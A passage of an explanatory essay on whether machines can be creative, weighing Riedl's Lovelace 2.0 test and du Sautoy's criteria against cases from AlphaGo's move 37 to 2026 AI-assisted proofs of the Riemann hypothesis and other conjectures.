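Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports a similar criticism of the original. Anyone with the resources to build the machine, and enough time, could also explain its output. Even a learning system would fail, because one could work out what data it needed. His own test drops explanation altogether and works as follows:

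1. A human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story or a painting, and sets constraints on it. A constraint can be anything that people can express in ordinary language.
2. A human referee, who should be an expert on that type of work, vetoes the request if it would be unrealistic for an average person.
3. The machine makes the work.
4. The machine passes if the evaluator is satisfied that the work is of the right type and meets all the constraints.

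Riedl's example is a request for a love story in which aliens kidnap the boy, and a talking cat helps the girl save the world. The combination is so odd that the machine is unlikely to find a finished story to copy. When Riedl wrote, most story generators needed people to describe the story's world in advance, and he judged that none could pass. Current language models can easily write such a story.

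To compare machines, each evaluator *i* in a group *H* runs a series of tests, with one constraint in the first, two in the second and so on, and stops at the first failure. If *n*ᵢ is the number of the test that the machine fails, its score is

score = (sum of all the *n*ᵢ) / |*H*|

where |*H*| is the number of evaluators. Suppose there are three evaluators, and a machine fails their fourth, sixth and eighth tests. Its score is (4 + 6 + 8)/3 = 6. Riedl calls this the mean number of challenges passed, but the machine passed only three, five and seven, which averages 5. The formula counts the failed test as well. This adds one to every machine's score and so doesn't affect the ranking.

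A bigger problem is that some constraints are much harder to meet than others. Asking for a story with a cat, a dog and a horse adds three constraints but hardly any difficulty. Most people could not write a story that reads the same backwards, though that is only one constraint. Riedl acknowledges that measuring difficulty may need further work. He also does not set a score at which we should call a machine creative or intelligent.

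Still, this test improves considerably on the 2001 test. Evaluators can run it without knowing how the machine works, and better interpretability research will not change the result. It also fits Lovelace's phrase "know how to order" rather well, because the evaluator orders a work without knowing a method for producing it.

In exchange, Riedl gives up most of what du Sautoy wants to know. Evaluators do not judge the work's aesthetic quality, and the standard is what an average unskilled person could manage, so a flat and clumsy story about the girl and the cat would pass. Riedl hopes that sceptical evaluators will be surprised when a machine meets constraints they expected it to fail, but that surprise is at the machine's ability, and the story itself may be entirely predictable.

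Franceschelli and Musolesi think evaluators could bring value, novelty and surprise back into the test through the constraints they choose. Riedl's rules are unclear on whether this is allowed, since "the ending must be moving" is easy to express in ordinary language but is also an aesthetic judgement. Evaluators could also assess quality by giving a human artist the same instructions and comparing the two works, a procedure described in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025).

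Lovelace 2.0 also does little to establish who originated the work. A programmer who guessed what evaluators would ask for could write thousands of story fragments for the machine to assemble, and the machine might do well for several rounds. The unusual constraints make this cheating laborious, but nobody checks for it. Bringsjord and his colleagues included the designer's knowledge in the original test to defeat trickery, but it plays no part in the result of Lovelace 2.0.

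### An inner world to express

Du Sautoy told New Humanist that a creative machine must also have an inner world it feels a need to share, a requirement that no version of the test includes. He takes from the psychologist Carl Rogers the idea that creativity is a need to express our inner world, and he wonders whether creativity and consciousness emerged together in humans. We can't know whether another person's pain is like our own, and he thinks art is a powerful way to match up our conscious experiences.

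Du Sautoy does not think this rules machines out forever. He sees no reason why they could not become conscious one day, though their consciousness would differ from ours. He denies that human consciousness has any extra mysterious ingredient, but he suspects that it may have needed a very long evolution that engineers can't speed up.

Requiring an inner world gives some content to the word "drive" in du Sautoy's definition of creativity. But it also means that a machine could pass his Lovelace test, take the extra step, and still not be creative. A reviewer in the Guardian objected that this makes the behavioural test insufficient, and that du Sautoy could have reached his conclusion without studying AI. The first point is right, because a painting or tune could then establish creativity only if we had some way of inferring an inner world from it, and du Sautoy does not offer one. The second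 is largely right too, because his reasons come from psychology and the purpose of art, and would be the same if no program had ever painted anything. Studying the programs can still show how much machines achieve without an inner world, which helps us decide how much the requirement matters.

Bringsjord connects creativity with consciousness in a way that is easier to test than du Sautoy's. He says in the 2022 interview that nobody can write a great novel without understanding what it feels like to be someone else, and that machines feel nothing. If both claims are true, no machine will ever write a great novel, so a machine that wrote one would disprove at least one of them. Such a novel would not refute du Sautoy's requirement, because he could accept that it was great and still deny that the machine had been creative.

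Du Sautoy's requirement also suits some fields better than others. A love song by someone who has never felt anything might well seem hollow once we knew this about the writer. It is harder to say what inner world his symmetrical object expresses. Its link with number theory would have been just as valuable if an unconscious program had found it.

A weaker requirement, agency, might be enough. Stokes and Paul argue in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency* that real creativity expresses agency, and that this is why people hesitate to call even beautiful AI images creative. Agency is roughly the capacity to act on goals of one's own, and it need not involve feelings. A mathematician who sets out to prove a theorem exercises agency even if the proof expresses nothing personal. But judges would still have to decide whether a goal is the machine's own or belongs to the person who typed the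 request.

### Appearing creative and being creative

Boden keeps these problems apart by asking four separate questions, which she calls the Lovelace questions because many people would answer them with Lovelace's objection. Franceschelli and Musolesi summarise them:

1. Can ideas from computing help us understand human creativity?
2. Could computers ever do things that at least appear to be creative?
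3. Could a computer ever appear to recognise creativity?
4. Could a computer ever really be creative, so that the originality of its work came from the machine itself?

Boden is most interested in the first question. In *Creativity in a Nutshell* she treats the attempt to build creative machines as a separate project, and puts "creativity" in quotation marks when describing it, because the computer need only appear creative. She considers the first three questions scientific, but not the fourth, which she calls partly a philosophical worry about meaning and partly "a disguised request for a moral political decision".

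Lovelace 2.0 addresses the second question, since the evaluator looks only at what the machine produces. The 2001 test is an attempt to answer the fourth by experiment. Du Sautoy takes up both questions. His three criteria concern how the work strikes people, and his remarks on consciousness concern what the machine is really like.

Boden's division lets a judge call a machine's painting new, surprising and valuable without first settling whether the machine has experiences. But she goes too far in treating the whole fourth question as unscientific, because part of it is factual. Someone with access to a machine's training data can search it for a melody the machine may have taken. Whether the machine has a point of view, or deserves the respect we give to artists, may well be a question for philosophy and politics.

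## The criteria applied to Go, music, painting, writing and mathematics

Du Sautoy's best evidence that a machine can be creative is a single move in a game of Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, played a five-game match against the champion Lee Sedol and won 4–1. On move 37 of the second game, it put a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Du Sautoy explained on the podcast The 21st Century Creative that players considered this a weak move so early in a game. The commentators thought Lee should now win, but he lost the game.

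### Move 37

DeepMind had first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions. It trained a second network on games that the program played against itself, to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game AlphaGo searched ahead, repeatedly picking for further study the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the move's average result in the search so far, and *P* is the probability that a human would play it. *N* is the number of times the search has visited the position, *n* is the number of times it has tried this move, and *c* is a constant. At first the search spends little time on a move that people rarely play, but AlphaGo will still choose it if the results are good enough. DeepMind estimated that a human would play move 37 about one time in 10,000.

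Du Sautoy told the Goethe-Institut that the move "clearly passed the three tests". Literal novelty means little here, because Go games diverge so fast that most positions at move 37 have never occurred before. The new idea was to play on the fifth line at that stage. DeepMind's estimate is better evidence of surprise, since it measures how far the move departed from human habit. It is not evidence of the move's value, because the board still had more than 300 empty points, and most of the moves that humans almost never play are blunders.

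Du Sautoy cites AlphaGo's win as evidence that the move had value. One win is weak evidence for a single move among more than 200, since Lee could have made a mistake later. More convincingly, du Sautoy told The 21st Century Creative that human players have since taken up the move, which meets his own standard of adoption. The commentators misjudged the move when they saw it, even though they had winning as a clear standard.

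The move looks exploratory, because it was legal under rules that AlphaGo never changed. Du Sautoy told the podcaster Joanna Penn in 2019 that it let people see how to play "in a completely new way", which sounds more like transformation. A judge could defend that description by treating the advice against early fifth-line moves as a rule of professional Go. But the advice was only a belief about how to win, and players could drop it without changing what counted as Go or as winning. In Wiggins's terms, AlphaGo changed how people search the space but didn't change the space itself.

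### What its makers could explain

Skavron's *More Than Human Creativity* summarises a March 2023 talk in which du Sautoy discussed the move, and reports that "nobody really understood how AlphaGo came up with this move". DeepMind's engineers did know how the search worked, and they could look up how unlikely the move was for a human and how highly the program rated it. But they could not explain, in terms a Go player could use, what the second network had detected in the position. The move therefore meets the Lovelace test's third condition if an explanation must be one people can follow, but not if a complete record of the calculation is enough.

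Du Sautoy argues that the credit for move 37 belongs to the code because a human Go player who had seen "that line of code" would have deleted it. There was no such line, since training had adjusted millions of numbers and none of them stood for move 37. His argument works better as a claim about top-down code, where an expert writing the rules by hand would have told the program not to play there. That is good evidence that the move did not express the coders' creativity. The people whose games trained the first network have a stronger claim to credit than the coders, and du Sautoy accepts that whoever contributes to a data set is "definitely part of its creations".

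AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, removed this complication because it learned without any human games. Du Sautoy incorrectly told Penn that it received only the grid, the pixels and a score, and had to learn "the rules of the game". DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules, which it needed to identify legal moves, search ahead and score finished games, but it had to learn strategy. DeepMind had given pixels and a score to an earlier program that played Atari video games, and AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, learned to plan without being given the rules.

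The mistake matters because du Sautoy goes on to call AlphaZero's achievement "almost true creativity; something from nothing". In Boden's terms, DeepMind gave AlphaZero a complete conceptual space and a way to evaluate what it found there. AlphaZero's exploration of that space without human examples is impressive, and no earlier Go player shares the credit, but it did not invent the space. As far as anyone knows, neither AlphaGo nor AlphaZero has an inner world, so du Sautoy's stricter requirement would deny that either was creative, even though he described AlphaGo's move 37 to Penn as "incredibly creative".

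### Music: the Continuator

Value is harder to judge in music than in Go because music has no winner. Du Sautoy's main musical example is the Continuator, which François Pachet developed at Sony's laboratory in Paris. It recorded which notes tended to follow which in the jazz pianist Bernard Lubat's playing, then improvised with him by call and response. Lubat recognised everything it played as his own style, but said it would have taken him years to develop some of the ideas. According to du Sautoy, listeners often mistook the machine for the human because its playing sounded richer.

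Du Sautoy told The 21st Century Creative that the program "wasn't pushing into the new". He later wrote in Media Evolution's *Collaboration not Competition* that it was "exploring new territory". The two remarks are compatible if the music was new to Lubat but stayed within his style, which would make it a clear case of exploration.

Du Sautoy adds that anyone who listens for more than five minutes gets bored, because the music has no direction. The Continuator chose each continuation based on a short run of recent notes, so it could sound like Lubat from moment to moment but had no plan for the whole piece. Pachet could in principle explain each choice by tracing it to something Lubat had played. The Continuator therefore fails the Lovelace test, even though it surprised Lubat.

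### Painting: the Christie's portrait

In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a blurred portrait of an imaginary man, for $432,500. The sellers were Obvious, a group of three people in Paris. They had used a generative adversarial network, in which one network, *G*, turns random numbers *z* into images while another, *D*, estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. Obvious signed the canvas with the formula for this contest:

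min over *G*, max over *D*: E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

The first E is an average over real paintings *x*, and the second is an average over random inputs *z*. *D* is trained to make the total large by telling real paintings from generated ones, and *G* is trained to make it small by producing paintings that *D* classifies as real.

Du Sautoy described the process to Penn differently, saying that one algorithm tried to make art that was new but not too new, while the other rejected anything derivative or chaotic. That description fits a variant called the creative adversarial network, which researchers at Rutgers University had designed to depart from known styles. The formula on the portrait does not reward novelty. *G* does best when its images are indistinguishable from the data, so the contest is a poor reason to call the portrait original.

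The credit is also hard to assign. Obvious relied heavily on code that Robbie Barrat, a young American artist and programmer, had shared online, and the data were thousands of portraits by earlier painters. Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues had invented the method. Obvious chose the data, then picked, framed and sold the image. Before applying du Sautoy's extra step, a judge would have to decide who counted as the coder and who had built the data set. The price is weak evidence of the picture's artistic value, since buyers were also paying for what Christie's presented as a first.

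### Writing: the Harry Potter chapter

Du Sautoy told Penn that of all the arts in his book, writing was the one where AI was furthest from matching people. One example is a chapter of a new Harry Potter story that the comedy group Botnik published in 2017, using software trained on J. K. Rowling's seven novels. When du Sautoy tried the software on his own books, it offered him 18 possible next words to choose from at each point. Ten such choices allow about 3.6 trillion sequences (18¹⁰). The software narrowed the vocabulary, but the person selected the words, and du Sautoy considers selection the creative part of mathematics. He complained that "Human writes with the aid of a computer" doesn't make a good news story.

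He also had an AI write a passage of *The Creativity Code* and told nobody where it was. He told the Goethe-Institut that his editor still didn't know. The passage escaped notice as machine writing, but du Sautoy was disappointed that he could easily identify its sources. Whether the sources can be identified is the right test for his extra step, and the passage did badly on it.

By 2023 du Sautoy had the same complaint about language models as about the Continuator. In *Collaboration not Competition*, he praises GPT-3 and ChatGPT but says their ideas generally fizzle out after a few pages. He thought this weakness also limited AI in mathematics, because he regarded a proof as "the mathematician's novel".

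### Good at conjectures, not yet at proofs

Du Sautoy's *Collaboration not Competition* is dated March 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it he argues that AI is promising at conjectures, or informed guesses about what is true, but cannot yet construct proofs as mathematicians do. He expects AI to acquire the necessary intuition eventually. A "not" is missing from the sentence stating that AI "is powerful enough" to construct such proofs, as the surrounding sentences show.

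His example of a conjecture comes from work on knots by DeepMind and his Oxford colleague Marc Lackenby, published in 2021. Mathematicians describe a knot by quantities called invariants, some geometric and others algebraic. The researchers trained a network to predict an algebraic invariant from geometric ones. Its predictions were far better than chance, which suggested a connection that nobody had noticed. The researchers then checked which inputs the predictions depended on most. The mathematicians still had to work out what the connection was. Their first conjecture was false, and they corrected it before proving a theorem. Du Sautoy's phrase "coming up with new conjectures" therefore overstates the network's contribution, which was a strong hint.

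Du Sautoy's judgement about proofs held for less than four years. In 2026 AI systems settled many open problems, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

### What Alpöge and Claude each did

The function Li(*x*) estimates how many primes there are up to *x*. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the error in this estimate never exceeds a fixed multiple of √*x* log *x*. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof the next day.

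*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge explains how he and Claude worked. The proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a new way to prove cases of an analogous hypothesis about curves over finite number systems. To show that a curve has few points, you construct a function that is zero *m* times over at each of them, as *x*² is zero twice over at 0. If the function can have at most *d* zeros, counting repetitions, the curve has at most *d*/*m* points. You check for repeated zeros with derivatives, which have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, so Stepanov's method did not carry over to the original hypothesis.

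Alpöge says he got the pair to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified problem, then guided them to the corresponding situation in the real one. This led them to try theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, and to use a long chain of lifts in place of repeated zeros. He says Claude then "began to leave me in awe" with tens of contributions. He singles out its suggestion for the length of the chain, which was √*X* lifts for a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, or a thousand for the primes up to a million.

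Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so he is not a neutral witness, but he is specific about his own substantial contribution. He chose the direction, and Claude made much of the progress near the end. Du Sautoy's extra step covers the coder and the builder of the data set, but Alpöge was the user, and a judge must also discount his ideas before crediting the machine.

An earlier result is easier to credit to Claude. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis when asked, but had found a related result as an "unintended byproduct". Nobody had ordered that result or known how to order it, so it is stronger evidence against Lovelace's objection than a requested theorem.

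### Does the proof tell a story?

The proof was unexpected. Mowshowitz notes that forecasters on the site Metaculus had recently put its likely date at around 2035. But the surprise there is that a machine could produce the proof at all. Claude's √*X* is a better example of what du Sautoy means by surprise, since Alpöge says that line alone will make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

The theorem's value is clear too. Yates points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", all of which now hold. Any correct proof, however dull, would have had this effect. In *Collaboration not Competition*, du Sautoy asks that a proof also tell a story that changes how people see mathematics, as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did.

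Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, reports that the code is 250,000 pages long and that mathematicians are still trying to make sense of it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, because mathematicians want to grasp the ideas that make a theorem true. A computer check can make them certain without giving them those ideas.

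They are right about what is missing, but "empty" is too strong. Length alone does not disqualify a proof. The classification of the finite simple groups, which du Sautoy admires, takes up more than 10,000 journal pages. Hardly anyone has read them all, but specialists understood the parts and could explain the plan to others. Alpöge's letter gives the beginnings of such a plan for the Riemann proof, with a known argument, an obstacle and an unexpected way round it. He expects others to simplify the proof greatly. A readable account of the argument might meet du Sautoy's demand, though the Lean code does not.

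Producing such an account could take a lot of work even when the machine writes in ordinary mathematical prose. In August Alpöge announced a solution to a famous problem about the six-dimensional sphere, in a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written" as to cause readers difficulty. If people end up supplying the account, they will deserve some of the credit for the proof's value by du Sautoy's standard, but they will not deserve credit for its truth.

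Du Sautoy might disagree, but news and web searches in early December 2026 found no comment from him on the year's results. The Riemann proof does not contradict one part of his position. He thought mathematicians' creativity lay partly in choosing which theorems were worth proving, and Bernhard Riemann had chosen this one in 1859.

### New combinations or new frameworks

The remaining question is whether any of this mathematics is transformational. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) argued that AI's results took two forms. Some were counterexamples, such as the one to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map given by polynomials can be reversed by another such map. The AI apparently found this counterexample by combining a learned intuition with extensive search, much as AlphaGo found move 37. Other results applied known techniques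 where nobody had thought to use them. For instance, an OpenAI model used ideas from algebraic number theory to disprove the unit distance conjecture, which proposed a limit on how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

In Boden's terms, these are exploration and combination. The article acknowledged that both take creativity, but said no AI had yet developed "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem. The article's guess was that this would change sooner rather than later.

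Two months later OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many constraints, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It is roughly that, if P and NP differ, as is generally believed, no efficient method can distinguish puzzles where almost all the constraints can be satisfied at once from those where hardly any can. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

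Her judgement is credible because she knew the existing techniques and would have recognised a rearrangement of them. It makes the August article's claim that "true novelty is still largely beyond their reach" hard to maintain, but it doesn't quite refute the claim about frameworks. A construction can be completely new and still obey all the existing rules, as du Sautoy's symmetrical object did. A framework gives other people concepts they can use on different problems, and nobody could have known within days of the proof's release whether it would do that.

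The Riemann proof is mostly combinational on Alpöge's description, since it joins Stepanov's method to theta lifts and combines a great deal of existing number theory. Its chain of lifts might amount to more. Mathematicians understood repeated zeros through derivatives, and the proof uses the chain for the same purpose where no derivatives exist, much as Bombelli kept the usual laws when he calculated with the square root of minus one. Yates suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37". Go players could see that move on the board and try it in their next game, but mathematicians will have to extract Claude's chain from 17 million lines of code before they can find out what else it is useful for.
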